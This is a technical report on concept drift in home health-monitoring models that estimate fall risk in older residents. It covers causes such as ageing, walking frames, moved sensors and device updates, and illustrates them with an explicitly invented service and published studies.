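# Concept drift in health-monitoring models for older residents: causes, detection and safe retraining

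## What home monitoring models predict and what drift means

Home health monitoring for older people uses sensors to estimate whether a person is becoming more likely to fall or become ill. The resident, meaning the person monitored in a private home, assisted living or a care home, usually has little to do. Ambient sensors such as motion detectors and door contacts run in the background, while wearables such as watches and pendants work only if somebody charges them and puts them on. Software turns the signals into measures such as walking speed, a statistical model turns the measures into a risk estimate, and a nurse or carer acts on it. *Floor Plan-Agnostic Detection of Gait Speed Drifts Using Ambient Sensors* (Vicini, Rudorfer and colleagues, 2026) cites industry figures that more than 2 million people in the United Kingdom use some form of technology-enabled care. *Clinical Outcomes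 of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* (Rama, Zuberi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies and found sensors being used to track chronic disease, detect acute deterioration and support treatment.

A predictive model learns from past data and stays accurate only while new data resemble the old in the ways that matter to the prediction. In home monitoring, the data can change when residents age, when they move out and others move in, when technicians replace sensors, and when winter alters routines. Changes over time that can make an accurate model wrong are usually called concept drift, though authors disagree about how broadly the term applies.

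### From a sensor event to a recorded fall

A home monitoring installation can be small. The trial protocol *Real-Time Detection of Behavioral Anomalies of Older People Using Artificial Intelligence* specifies at least four infrared motion detectors (bedroom, kitchen, living room and entrance hall) and one contact sensor on the front door. Each detector sends a message when its state changes. Vicini and colleagues write the message as e = (s, t, σ), where s is the sensor, t the time and σ the status, ON or OFF.

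Features are numbers computed from raw sensor messages and passed to a model. For example, if the hall detector sends ON at 02:14:07 and the bathroom detector sends ON at 02:14:13, the two messages give a room transition of six seconds in the middle of the night. *A Survey of Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Bouchabou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) lists common features, including the number of events in a time window, the time of day and the time between sensor transitions. Night-time activity can be measured simply by counting the messages between midnight and five in the morning. Skubic, Guevara and Rantz (2015), in *Automated Health Alerts Using In-Home Sensor Data for Embedded Health Assessment*, started with 22 features.

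Gait speed, or walking speed in metres per second, is harder to estimate because motion detectors don't measure distance. If the installer has a floor plan, the software can divide the length of a path by the time the resident takes to cross it. Vicini and colleagues use only the crossing times. They discard times shorter than about a second, which occur where two detectors overlap, and times longer than about a minute, when the resident has probably stopped to do something else. They then take a low percentile of each day's remaining times. The day's fastest crossing worked best in their simulated flats, but they expect real homes to need a less extreme percentile.

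Vicini and colleagues follow the convention that 0.10 m/s is the smallest clinically important change in walking speed. A resident walking at 0.8 m/s covers four metres in 5.0 seconds, and at 0.7 m/s the same walk takes 5.7 seconds. The system therefore has to detect a difference of only 0.7 seconds, even though some crossings include pauses, such as stopping to pick up a letter.

The model converts the week's features into a risk score, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert. Rantz, Skubic and colleagues describe sensors in continuous use in housing for older people that measure gait speed, stride length and stride time every day, assess fall risk automatically and alert healthcare providers. Fall detection instead identifies falls that have already happened. *Leveraging AI to Advance Age-Friendly Care in the Veterans Health Administration* cites a video system that shortened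 the time residents spent on the ground after unwitnessed falls. Staff who answer a fall alert can see at once whether it was right, but nobody can check a risk score on the day because it concerns the coming weeks.

Checking a model's predictions requires a record of each prediction and its outcome. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside hospital record systems, stores every live prediction with its time, its features and the patient's identifier. A scheduled program later looks up what happened, for instance whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days, and attaches that outcome to the stored prediction. This outcome is the label, which a model learns from. A home service needs the same arrangement, with fall reports instead of readmissions.

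This report's running example is an invented service, with invented numbers, that monitors 200 residents. Every Monday its model gives each resident a score, the estimated chance of a fall in the next four weeks. About 20 residents fall in each four-week period, so the average chance is 10 per cent. An alert leads to a visit from a physiotherapist. After four weeks the service records whether the resident fell, and this record is the score's label. The service therefore cannot fully check a score issued on 2 March until 30 March. If a physiotherapist's visit prevents a fall, a high score is paired with the label "no fall", which complicates any later retraining.

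### The shared model and the resident's baseline

Developers fit the model in this service once, to the readings and labels of many people, and then apply it to all 200 residents. One resident could not supply enough labels for her own model. The average resident has a 10 per cent chance of a fall in each four-week period, so she has a fall in only about 1.3 of the 13 periods in a year.

A baseline, by contrast, is a record of one resident's usual readings, against which the system compares new ones. *Developing a system that can automatically detect health changes using transfer times* (Baldewijns, Luca and colleagues, 2016) used cameras in the homes of four older adults to measure how long each took to cross a fixed zone. The system calculates a resident's normal level and variation from the first 14 days of daily medians, then alerts a healthcare worker when later values depart too far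 from them in either direction. The method needs no labels, so it can work before anyone has fallen, but it does not estimate the probability of a fall. Both a quick recovery from an operation and a decline in health can set off the alarm.

The same reading can be ordinary for one person and alarming for another. One resident may have walked at a steady 0.7 m/s for years, while a neighbour who slows from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s still walks faster but has changed far more. Some measures can't be compared between homes. *Using Indoor Movement Complexity in Smart Homes to Detect Frailty* (Fritz et al., 2026) computed an index of how varied a resident's movements were. The index ran from about −34 to −32 in a home with 11 sensors and from about −71 to −69 in one with 22, so the study compared each home only with itself. A shared model can still use such a measure if it receives the difference from the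 resident's baseline instead of the raw value. The baseline and the shared model can then go out of date independently, the baseline when the resident's normal pattern changes and the model when the link it learned between readings and falls no longer holds.

### Inputs, outcome rates and the link between them

Let X stand for a resident's features in a given week, and let Y be 1 if the resident falls within four weeks and 0 otherwise. The distribution of the two together splits into two factors:

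P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how common each set of readings is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of a fall for a resident with those readings. The overall rate of falls, P(Y), is the average of P(Y|X) over all residents. Dividing the 200 invented residents by one feature, whether they walk slower than 0.8 m/s, shows how these quantities change.

| Invented situation | Slow walkers | Their chance of a fall | Other residents | Their chance of a fall | Expected number who fall |
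|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 40 | 30% | 160 | 5% | 20 |
| Frailer residents move in | 80 | 30% | 120 | 5% | 30 |
| Slow walkers start a new sedative | 40 | 55% | 160 | 5% | 30 |
| Handrails and night lights go in | 40 | 15% | 160 | 5% | 14 |

The arrival of frailer residents is an input shift, a change in P(X). There are twice as many slow walkers, but each has the same 30 per cent chance as before, so a model that learned this figure correctly is still correct. An input shift can still reduce accuracy, even when the relationship between inputs and outcome is unchanged, because the model may receive readings that were rare in its training data (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*). If only three people in the training data walked below 0.5 m/s, the model's estimate for a dozen newcomers at that speed is close to a guess.

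When 30 residents fall where 20 fell before, the outcome rate P(Y) has risen from 10 to 15 per cent. The newcomers and the sedative produce the same total, so the count alone can't identify the cause. The shared model may need no correction if the newcomers account for the rise, but if the sedative does, the model now gives slow walkers a 30 per cent risk when the true figure is 55. An analyst therefore has to measure inputs and outcomes separately. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, on a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration, does this with the change in the outcome's prevalence and a standardised difference for each input. At a new site, nobody knows the outcome rate until events have accumulated. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a cardiac monitoring model whose training hospital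 had a deterioration rate of about 4.4 per cent per five-minute window; at the next hospital, the developers plan to estimate the rate from the first 500 patient-days.

The sedative causes strict concept drift, a change in P(Y|X), because residents walk as they did before but the same gait now carries a higher risk of falling. Handrails and night lights change P(Y|X) in the other direction, so the model predicts twice as many falls among slow walkers as occur. The cardiac paper describes a similar clinical case, in which a hospital intervenes earlier and so sees fewer deteriorations among patients in the same physiological state. Sensor data alone cannot reveal this kind of change. In the invented service, every feature has the same distribution before and after the sedative, and only the fall records differ.

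### Two senses of "concept drift"

Many authors use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data. *One or two things we know about concept drift*, a survey of monitoring methods, applies the term whenever that distribution differs between two observations. Khan and Sadaoui likewise define it as a change in the joint distribution P(X, Y) between two times. They call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) alone "virtual" drift. Papers on clinical models more often keep the term for changes in P(Y|X) and call changes in the inputs "covariate shift". The cardiac paper and *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* both do this.

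The term "concept drift" is used more loosely than its definitions allow. *A survey on detecting healthcare concept drift in AI/ML models* defines it by the relationship between input and target, then illustrates its sudden form with abrupt changes in health values, which are inputs. Even *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring* illustrates the strict sense with the pandemic's effect on hospital occupancy models, where admissions moved towards higher-risk patients, which is at least partly a change in who arrived. When a product is said to "detect concept drift", readers therefore need to know which distribution it monitors, because a detector that receives only sensor readings can miss the sedative case entirely. From here on, this report uses "concept drift" in the strict sense and "drift" alone in the wide sense.

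### Sudden, gradual and seasonal drift

Any of these changes can happen at different speeds. Sudden drift happens at once, as when a technician moves a detector or a public emergency keeps everyone indoors. Gradual drift builds up over months or years, most obviously as a resident ages. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish gradual change, in which old and new patterns alternate until the new one prevails, from incremental change, which passes through intermediate stages. The difference matters little in practice for a resident who slows slightly each month, and "gradual" can cover both. Seasonal drift returns with the time of year. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of winter, when people become less active and have higher heart rates.

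Continuous measurement makes these patterns visible. *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer's Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy* notes that occasional walking tests in a clinic can hardly distinguish an abrupt loss of function from a slow one. Even with continuous data, the pattern can be hard to identify while it is happening. Two women in the study by Fritz and colleagues lived through roughly a month of wildfire smoke. One woman's movement index dropped steeply for less than four weeks and then recovered. The other's jumped at about day 231 and stayed at its new level for the rest of the record. In the first days of either change, an analyst could not have told whether it would last.

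### When a resident's walk slows

Vicini and colleagues use "drift" to mean a change in the resident that their system should detect. They look for gait speed drift, a change in how fast the resident walks, by testing whether the most recent week's crossing times differ from those of the first week. An engineer who maintains a predictive model might run the same test on the same numbers and interpret the result as input shift, a reason to inspect the model. These interpretations don't conflict in Vicini and colleagues' experiments because the data come from a simulator, where one agent, alone in a studio flat, walks at constant speed for 100 days and then more slowly. Slower walking is the only possible cause of longer crossing times in that simulation.

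In an occupied home, a change in a measurement can have several causes. Suppose the usual recorded time for a resident of the invented service to walk from hall to kitchen rises from 5.0 to 5.7 seconds. She may be weaker, after an infection or with a failing heart, in which case the measurement and the higher score are both right and the alert should go out. Or she may walk exactly as before, but a cleaner has knocked the kitchen detector so that it responds later, or a new armchair has lengthened her route. The alert is then false, and the sensor or its settings need correcting. She may also have started using a walking frame, which makes her slower but, let us suppose, steadier. In that case the measurement is right but the score is wrong, because the shared model learned what a 5.7-second crossing implies from people who walked unaided.

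Confusing these explanations causes problems either way. If staff mistake illness for a technical fault and reset her baseline, the system treats her slower walk as normal and stops issuing warnings. If they mistake the knocked detector for illness, a physiotherapist makes a needless visit and the alerts continue. Wider sensor research is of limited help because much of it aims to make systems insensitive to such changes. *Machine Learning Techniques for Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sakurai and colleagues, 2024) sorts the differences that disrupt activity-recognition models by device, time, person and home layout. Its example of change over time is a person whose walking pattern alters with health. Software that only has to recognise walking should adapt to that change, but health monitoring has to detect it.

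In real homes, these causes also occur together. One woman in the study by Fritz and colleagues came to rely on a walker full-time after her second stay in hospital, during the smoke, and then recovered with physical therapy. Her movement index rose as she improved, but she was also receiving more visitors, and a motion detector does not distinguish guests from the resident. Across the 11 residents, the index correlated very weakly with nurses' frailty scores (−0.055), and it changed even in the three people whose frailty never did. The researchers could interpret individual cases because they had information from outside the movement data. When a sensor went silent, they checked battery records to see whether it had failed or the resident had stopped using the room, and a nurse telephoned every week to ask about health, daily routines and visitors.

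## Changes in residents' walking and health

Residents age, fall ill, recover, start and stop medicines, and begin using walking aids. Any of these changes can alter the readings a model receives, P(X), the risk associated with given readings, P(Y|X), or both. If one of the model's features records the change, the resident has only moved to a different part of what the model already learned. Otherwise, the model cannot distinguish between residents who can have identical readings but different risks.

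### Ageing and the months before a fall

As people age, they walk more slowly, take shorter strides and fewer steps per minute, and spend more time with both feet on the ground, as *Validation of the ADAMO Care Watch for step counting in older adults* summarises. For a shared model trained on people of many ages, this mainly changes P(X). A woman who slows from 0.9 to 0.75 m/s over three years comes to resemble other residents in the training data. P(Y|X) also changes if she develops risks that do not show in her gait. Rehab Management's *Walking speed and fall prevention*, a trade article, lists poor vision among the causes of falls, and someone with failing sight may still cross a familiar hall at her usual speed.

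Walking speed is an imperfect guide to who will fall. *Predictive Accuracy of Gait Speed for Falls* pooled individual data on 7,608 people from 28 studies and linked walking below 0.8 m/s to a higher risk of falling, but the analysis was done because nobody had established how well speed separates future fallers from other people. In-home studies test the narrower question of whether a change in one person's speed gives warning.

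Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Using Embedded Sensors in Independent Living to Predict Gait Changes and Falls*, drew on ten years of sensor data from apartments for older people. Kinect depth cameras recorded the gait of 13 residents who fell, 69 times in all, and 10 who did not, for between 3 and 48 months each. After a cumulative change in speed of 2.54 cm/s, the odds of a fall within three weeks were 4.22 times the odds after no change. That change is about a quarter of the 0.10 m/s that clinicians treat as important. Slowing by that much adds 0.16 seconds to a four-metre walk at 0.8 m/s.

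The university's press release, which Medical Xpress carried as *Sensor systems identify senior citizens at risk of falling within three weeks* (2016), gave an 86.3 per cent probability of falling within three weeks of a 5 cm/s decline in walking speed. That corresponds to odds of 6.3 (the probability of falling divided by the probability of not falling). If every decline of 2.54 cm/s multiplies the odds by 4.22, as in a standard logistic model, a decline of 5 cm/s multiplies them by about 17. Dividing 6.3 by 17 gives odds of 0.37, or a probability of 27 per cent, for a resident whose gait has not changed. Either these residents fell very often, or the data over-represent the weeks before falls.

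The starting risk of a fall is much lower elsewhere. *Using New Camera-Based Technologies for Gait Analysis in Older Adults* cites World Health Organization figures that 28 to 35 per cent of people over 65 fall each year. If a third fall in a year, roughly 2.3 per cent fall in any three weeks, and a 17-fold increase in the odds raises that to 29 per cent. So even if the odds ratio were the same in a home with this lower starting risk, the probability of a fall within three weeks would be well below 86.3 per cent.

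The odds ratio is uncertain because the 69 falls involved only 13 people and so are not independent observations. If three residents accounted for most of the falls, the figure of 4.22 mainly describes how those three walked beforehand. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, makes chance an unlikely explanation only if the analysis allowed for repeated falls by the same person, and it does not show whether residents elsewhere would follow the same pattern. Phillips and colleagues call their results preliminary. The results are a good reason to record changes in walking speed, but they are too weak to justify an alarm threshold of 5 cm/s or telling a family the probability of a fall.

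A larger comparison comes from ORCATECH, an Oregon research centre that has monitored older people in their own homes for many years. *Intelligent Systems For Assessing Aging Changes* (Kaye, Maxwell and colleagues, 2011) describes one of its cohorts, 265 people who had sensors in their homes for an average of 33 months. *When Will My Patient Fall?* (Piau, Mattek and colleagues, 2019) uses that cohort and a second one to compare 55 people who later fell with 70 controls. Clinical tests at the start showed no major difference between the groups, but over the three months before a fall, the fallers' walking speed declined by 0.1 cm/s per week relative to the controls.

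That adds up to about 1.3 cm/s, half the change in the Phillips study, and lengthens a four-metre walk by less than a tenth of a second. It is an average over 55 people whose records the researchers aligned by the date of the fall. A nurse looking at one resident's graph does not know when a fall will happen, and day-to-day variation can easily exceed 1.3 cm/s. In both studies, slowing tended to precede falls, but neither shows how many residents in an ordinary service who slow by a given amount go on to fall.

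The ORCATECH fallers' walking speeds also varied less in the last month and the last week before the fall than they had three months before it. This is possibly because a weakening person stops taking faster walks and takes only slow ones. Software that warns only when speeds become more variable would miss this change.

For that reason, a full record of speeds is more useful than an average. Austin, Hayes and colleagues (2011), in *Unobtrusive monitoring of the longitudinal evolution of in-home gait velocity data*, used infrared motion sensors to estimate the whole distribution of a resident's walking speeds and tracked it over time. The method detected both abrupt and slower changes in function in the records of two ORCATECH participants, but this small demonstration gives no rate of missed declines or false alarms.

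### Hip fracture and recovery

A hip fracture changes every walking measure at once, and the measures keep changing for months during recovery. In *Digital mobility outcomes to describe real-world walking during recovery*, Becker, Eckert and colleagues (2026) recruited 564 people within a year of hip surgery and asked them to wear a sensor on the lower back for a week. The median step count was 515 for people in the first two weeks after surgery, 1,595 for those between two and six weeks, 3,063 for those between six weeks and six months, and 3,949 for those later in the year. Median speed in walks of more than 30 seconds was 0.56 m/s in the first group and 0.80 m/s in the last.

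The figures come from different people at each stage, so they do not track any one person's recovery. Norwegian hospitals supplied 88 per cent of the earliest group and German hospitals 73 per cent of the next, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the hospital or country. Berge, Paraschiv-Ionescu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of Real-World Digital Mobility Outcomes*, cite estimates that 40 to 60 per cent of patients never regain their earlier mobility. The same kind of fracture can therefore change one resident's readings temporarily and another's permanently.

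P(Y|X) is likely to change as well. A resident who has recovered to 0.7 m/s has a repaired hip, a recent fall and perhaps some pain, while a neighbour who has walked at that speed for years may have none of these. Unless the model has a feature for recent surgery, it treats both women alike. Activity is even harder to interpret, because someone who takes 500 steps a day has fewer occasions to fall than someone who takes 4,000. In the first weeks at home, a low count may therefore reflect lack of exposure as much as frailty.

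### When a resident takes up a walking frame

A walking frame is the clearest example of how P(X) and P(Y|X) can move in opposite directions, because it can slow residents down while making them less likely to fall. Suppose that ten of the invented service's 160 faster walkers are unsteady and walk just above 0.8 m/s. Their true chance of a fall in four weeks is 20 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the other 150. After a physiotherapist gives each of the ten a frame, they slow to 0.75 m/s and their chance of a fall drops to 10 per cent.

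| Invented service | Slow walkers | Their true chance | Others | Their true chance | Expected falls | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the frames | 40 | 30% | 160 | 5% | 20 | 20 |
| After the frames | 50 | 26% | 150 | 4% | 19 | 22.5 |

The model raises each of the ten residents' scores from 5 to 30 per cent just as their true risk halves. There are now more slow walkers, which is an input shift, and the chance of a fall has dropped in both speed groups, which is concept drift. The chance changed in both groups only because these ten people, with their own levels of risk, moved from one group to the other. Nothing changed for the other 190 residents.

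Adding "uses a frame" as a feature may not solve the problem. Carers give frames to residents who already seem unsteady, so frame users in the training data may well fall more often than other residents, even if the frame protects every one of them. A model fitted to such data would raise a resident's score on the day she received a frame. To estimate the frame's own effect, developers would need to compare frame users with equally unsteady residents who don't have one.

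### Medicines, dementia and Parkinson's disease

The sedative in the earlier example changed P(Y|X) but not the resident's walking. Real medicines can do the same or change both. Rehab Management lists sleeping pills, medicines for anxiety and pain, and those that lower blood pressure or blood sugar among the medicines that raise the risk of falls. A blood-pressure tablet that makes a resident dizzy when she stands up may not affect how fast she crosses the hall a minute later. If a sedative also makes her slow and drowsy by day, her readings change too, and the score may rise for roughly the right reason, but not necessarily by the right amount.

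Treatment can also lower the risk of falling at a given walking speed. According to the Centre for Brain Health's *Slower walking older adults at risk for falls benefit the most*, research in Canada suggests that home strength and balance exercises reduce later falls among people who have already fallen, particularly slow walkers. If the exercises make a slow resident steadier but not much faster, a model trained before the programme will overestimate her risk.

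Dementia usually affects both distributions. *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer's Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy* notes that walking slows before doctors diagnose dementia, so P(X) may start to shift before anything appears in the resident's medical record. Later, she may forget to use her frame or misjudge a step, and then the same walking speed carries more risk than it did. The data also become patchier, because people with memory problems struggle to remember to wear and charge a device. Software that treats a missing day as a day without steps will then record a collapse in activity. Fixed sensors don't depend on the resident's memory, but they also miss data. *Measuring Gait Variables Using Computer Vision to Assess Mobility and Fall Risk* reports that a Kinect sensor in a residential dementia unit failed to track the body in about half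 of the recorded walks.

*Methods for Spatiotemporal Analysis of Human Gait* reports that some measures of gait variability correlate with the presence and severity of Parkinson's disease and with the risk of falling. If the model receives only a daily median speed, a resident whose walking becomes erratic around the same median has a higher risk, but the input X stays the same. Adding a measure of variability turns much of this concept drift into an input shift, which the model can handle if its training data included enough people with the disease.

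### How slow walking distorts the measurements

Wearables often measure weak walkers less accurately than strong ones, although the discussion so far has assumed that sensors measure both equally well. Tedesco, Sica and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of consumer-level and research-grade activity trackers in ambulatory settings*, tested six trackers on 18 older adults, and all six became less accurate as people walked more slowly. Özel, Yakşi and colleagues (2026), in *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor*, compared an Apple Watch and a waist-worn pedometer with a physiotherapist's hand count.

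| Walking condition | Mean steps, hand count | Error of watch | Error of waist pedometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes, no aid | 622 | +1.9% | +4.4% |
| Six minutes, forearm crutch | 627 | −9.5% | +2.2% |
| Six minutes, rolling walker | 626 | −36.4% | +4.3% |
| Treadmill at 0.89 m/s | 232 | −0.1% | +3.9% |
| Treadmill at 0.45 m/s | 183 | −16.3% | −44.8% |

People took as many steps with a rolling walker (a wheeled frame) as without one, but the watch missed over a third of them, probably because a hand on the handlebar does not swing. A service using wrist-worn devices could therefore record a steep drop in activity on the day a resident gets her frame, even if she walks as much as before. Wearing the sensor at the waist avoids this problem, but the pedometer missed nearly half the steps at the slowest speed. The 42 participants were independent adults with an average age of about 61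 who used the aids only for the test, so the percentages may not apply to people who lean on a frame every day. Errors can be larger among patients. *Wearable technology for mobility measurement in orthopedics and traumatology* found that wrist devices often recorded no steps at all in slow walkers with leg injuries.

Speed estimates can also err the other way. Berge and colleagues compared a lower-back sensor with a more elaborate reference system during 164 walks by 11 people who had broken a hip. The six with better physical function averaged 0.70 m/s, and the sensor gave 0.68. The five with poorer function averaged 0.59 m/s, but the sensor gave 0.70, which made them appear slightly faster than the stronger group. The researchers suggest that slow steps produce a fainter acceleration signal, and that the formula for stride length assumes a symmetrical gait, which many people lack after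 a fracture.

A study of eleven people is too small to establish the size of this error, and not all of the weakest walkers showed it. One participant with a very low function score had some of the smallest errors. Only two participants used a walking aid, a single cane or crutch, so the study provides little evidence about walking frames. But *Mobilise-D insights to estimate real-world walking speed in multiple conditions*, which validated the same kind of sensor in 97 people, also found smaller errors in groups without major gait impairment. The average error in daily life was 0.09 to 0.13 m/s, about as large as the change that clinicians want to detect. Averaging many walks reduces random errors but does not remove an overestimate that grows with weakness.

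Becker and colleagues expected this bias to affect the newest patients most, and their figures fit that. Average speed in a supervised four-metre test was 0.35 m/s among people in the first two weeks and 0.91 m/s among those in the second half of the year, while the sensor's medians for longer walks ranged only from 0.56 to 0.80 m/s. Part of the gap arises because people tend to walk faster under observation. Hayes, Hagler and colleagues (2009), in *Unobtrusive assessment of walking speed in the home using inexpensive PIR sensors*, found that a timed clinical walk overestimated typical speed in 18 people. This would explain why the recovered patients' readings were lower at home, but not why the newest patients' sensor readings were higher than their test results.

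The usual remedy is to discard short walks, which give the worst speed estimates. Berge and colleagues found that the average error in their weaker group was 27 per cent over all walks and 19 per cent in walks longer than 30 seconds. But frail people take very few walks that long. The median number was one among Becker and colleagues' newest patients and ten among those furthest into recovery, so discarding short walks removes most data from the people whose condition is most uncertain.

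Error of this kind produces concept drift even if the link between true walking and falls never changes. Let G be the resident's true gait and X the reading. If the reading tells us nothing about falls beyond what it reveals about gait, then

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|G) · P(G|X), summed over the possible values of G.

Suppose that strong walkers have a 10 per cent chance of a fall and weak walkers have a 30 per cent chance. At installation, a fifth of the residents with a reading of 0.70 m/s are weak, so their average chance is 14 per cent. Three years later, half of them are weak, but the sensor still gives 0.70. The average chance at that reading is now 20 per cent, although P(Y|G) has not changed. The residents' decline should have appeared in the inputs, but instead the same reading now corresponds to a higher fall risk, which the inputs alone do not reveal.

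Sensors fixed in the home avoid some of these errors, though the evidence comes mostly from easy conditions. Rodrigues, Hewston and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability and validity of a non-wearable indoor positioning system*, tested a radar sensor on 35 older adults in a clinic and found almost perfect agreement with a pressure-sensitive walkway. Participants walked alone and straight towards the radar, and the researchers did not test sideways movement or several people at once. Six participants skipped some of the harder walks, and five of them used a walker, so the results include fewer difficult walks by the kind of resident whose measurements most need checking.

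### Admissions, deaths and moves

Turnover among residents can change a service's overall readings even if each person's readings stay the same. Medical Xpress reports that residents of TigerPlace, the Missouri retirement community where Phillips and colleagues worked, lived there independently for four years on average, against 22 months nationally. A service with 200 places, always full, would take in about 50 new residents a year if the average stay were four years, and about 109 if it were 22 months. At the higher rate, most of the residents being scored would soon be people whose data was not used to train the model.

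Many of the residents with the worst outcomes die or move out. Up to 10 per cent of patients die within 30 days of a hip fracture, and about 10 per cent of survivors move into a care home, according to figures that Becker and colleagues cite. The slow walkers who remain may therefore be more robust than those who left. If so, P(Y|X) decreases among long-standing residents even if nobody's health has improved.

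Turnover can also hide decline. Suppose that the invented service's residents walk at 0.90 m/s on average and that each slows by 0.03 m/s over a year. At the end of the year, 50 residents who now average 0.70 m/s leave, and 50 newcomers who average 0.82 m/s replace them. The overall average is again 0.90 m/s, so an engineer who checks only that figure sees no drift, although all 150 residents who stayed have slowed.

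The frailer newcomers in the earlier example caused only an input shift, because they had the same risk as existing residents with the same readings. But if the service starts to accept people straight from hospital, a newcomer who walks at 0.7 m/s may be recovering from surgery while her neighbour at the same speed is stable. The average risk at that speed then changes with the proportion of each group. Analysts cannot separate the two groups from walking data alone, but they can if admission records include the reason for joining.

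## Changes in homes, devices and seasons

A resident's readings can change while her health stays the same. If a technician moves a detector, the resident's readings change but her gait and risk of falling do not, so both P(X) and P(Y|X) shift. Seasons and public emergencies affect behaviour itself. A healthy resident may take fewer steps in January than in July, and a model that associates few steps with frailty will raise her score.

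### Moved sensors and furniture

Suppose the invented service times a resident over four metres of hallway between two motion detectors. She walks at 0.8 m/s and takes 5.0 seconds. A decorator takes down the second detector and puts it back half a metre further along. At the same speed, she now takes 5.6 seconds, and software that still assumes four metres calculates 0.71 m/s. She appears to have slowed by 0.09 m/s, close to the 0.10 m/s loss that clinicians treat as important. A new sofa that adds half a metre to her route has the same effect. Using only crossing times does not solve the problem, because the software still compares the longer crossing with a baseline from the shorter one.

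A detector's position also determines which movements it registers. Serban, Soreq and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of COVID-19 on the home behaviours*, used infrared detectors that had a range of up to 9 metres and were most sensitive at about 3 metres. If a resident moves her armchair from 3 metres to 7 metres from the detector, it may miss small movements such as reaching for a cup, and the living room appears less active. The standard kit in that study covered five main rooms, and some homes had more. A resident who starts sleeping in a spare room without a detector no longer appears in the night-time data.

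Moving a detector changes only the features that depend on it, usually from one day to the next. Weakness would normally slow a resident throughout the home, so staff can check whether she has slowed on other routes too.

### Wi-Fi sensing in a changed room

Some experimental systems use ordinary Wi-Fi equipment instead of motion detectors. A person's body alters the paths of radio signals between a transmitter and a receiver, and software infers the person's activity from the received signals. Furniture also reflects the signals. *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (2025) lists furniture placement and device position among the causes of differences between sites, and *maxVSTAR* (2025) adds antenna set-ups and driver versions.

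Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection*, trained a model on laboratory recordings of one person doing twelve activities, such as walking and lying down. Its median accuracy was 96.6 per cent on further recordings from the same set-up. They then used eleven other sets of recordings to test whether the model's uncertainty revealed a change in receiver position, person, session or room. An uncertainty threshold that wrongly flagged 5.2 per cent of familiar samples caught 82.5 per cent of the altered ones, but the detection rate varied widely between receiver positions.

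Moving devices can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. *CREWS* (2026) describes a system of cooperating Wi-Fi devices and compares it with an existing method, FewSense. When the researchers spread the devices over two areas instead of keeping them all in the more favourable one, FewSense recognised only 17.84 per cent of activities. Adapting it with ten examples per activity raised this to 27.24 per cent. The researchers were testing their own rival system, which performed better, so these figures may show FewSense at its worst. They still illustrate a distinction in *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) between data that change once, at installation, and data that keep changing afterwards. Examples recorded on installation day can help a model adjust to a new home, but not to later changes such as new furniture.

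There is much less evidence about furniture alone. *Less is More* (2026) reports a 12-day Wi-Fi deployment in a lived-in room and mentions growing houseplants, small furniture adjustments and daily temperature changes as sources of variation. These occurred together, so the recordings do not show how much the furniture mattered. The clinic test of radar by Rodrigues and colleagues gives little guidance on how radar would perform in a bedroom after somebody moves the bed. A service that uses either technology should recheck its accuracy when a resident rearranges a room.

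### Visitors, partners and pets

If a partner moves in and both people go to the bathroom twice a night, the bathroom detector records four visits instead of two, and the model may respond as if the resident were ill. When the partner leaves, the count falls back to two. A large dog can trigger extra detections at any hour.

Other people can also hide a decline. Vicini and colleagues' method relies on fast crossings, so if a carer starts to visit every morning and walks briskly from the hall to the kitchen, those crossings may be the carer's, and the resident can slow down without affecting the estimate. The system can also record a crossing that nobody made if one person sets off the hall detector and another sets off the kitchen detector three seconds later.

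Measures of time outside have a similar weakness. Serban and colleagues' software records an outing when a door opens and closes and no indoor movement follows. That works for someone who lives alone, as ten of their 31 participants did. In the other 21 homes, a partner who stays in sets off the detectors while the resident is out, so the software measures how long the home is empty. A service therefore needs to know who lives in each home and when that changes.

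### Failing batteries and replacement devices

When the battery in a bathroom detector dies, software that treats missing messages as inactivity records that the resident no longer gets up at night. A model that has learned that frequent night visits raise the risk of a fall will then lower her risk score. A battery that fails intermittently may be harder to recognise, because a gradual loss of messages looks like a gradual decline in activity. Serban and colleagues had one team monitor the incoming data in near real time and another deal with failed sensors. A service can also compare many homes to see whether one type of device has developed a fault.

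Replacing a motion detector can change the number of messages recorded for the same activity. After each message, the detector sends nothing for a set time, which was 30 seconds in that study. A resident who is busy in the kitchen for ten minutes can therefore produce about 20 messages. If the installer leaves a replacement detector on a 60-second setting, the same ten minutes produce about ten, and her kitchen activity suddenly appears to halve.

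Different hardware can have this effect even if the settings match. In *Same Signal, Different Story*, Portner, Gringoli and colleagues (2026) sent the same signals to several commercial Wi-Fi receivers at once, so that any differences had to come from the receivers. Activity-recognition models became much less accurate when they ran on a different receiver from the one used in training. Adjusting for differences in gain, or amplification, recovered up to 75 per cent of the lost accuracy. Replacing a household's Wi-Fi receiver could therefore disrupt a sensing model, but a fairly simple correction might restore much of its accuracy.

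### Updates that change a watch's measurements

A manufacturer can also change a device's measurements through a software update alone. In *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement*, Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues (2025) compared people's data from the week before and the week after they upgraded watchOS, the watch's operating system. The researchers also compared the two weeks before each upgrade with each other to see how much activity varied without an upgrade.

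| Upgrade | Exercise minutes, week after against week before | Same comparison over the two weeks before the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| watchOS 5 to 6 | +1% | −1% |
| watchOS 6 to 7 | −8% | +10% |
| watchOS 7 to 8 | +13% | 0% |
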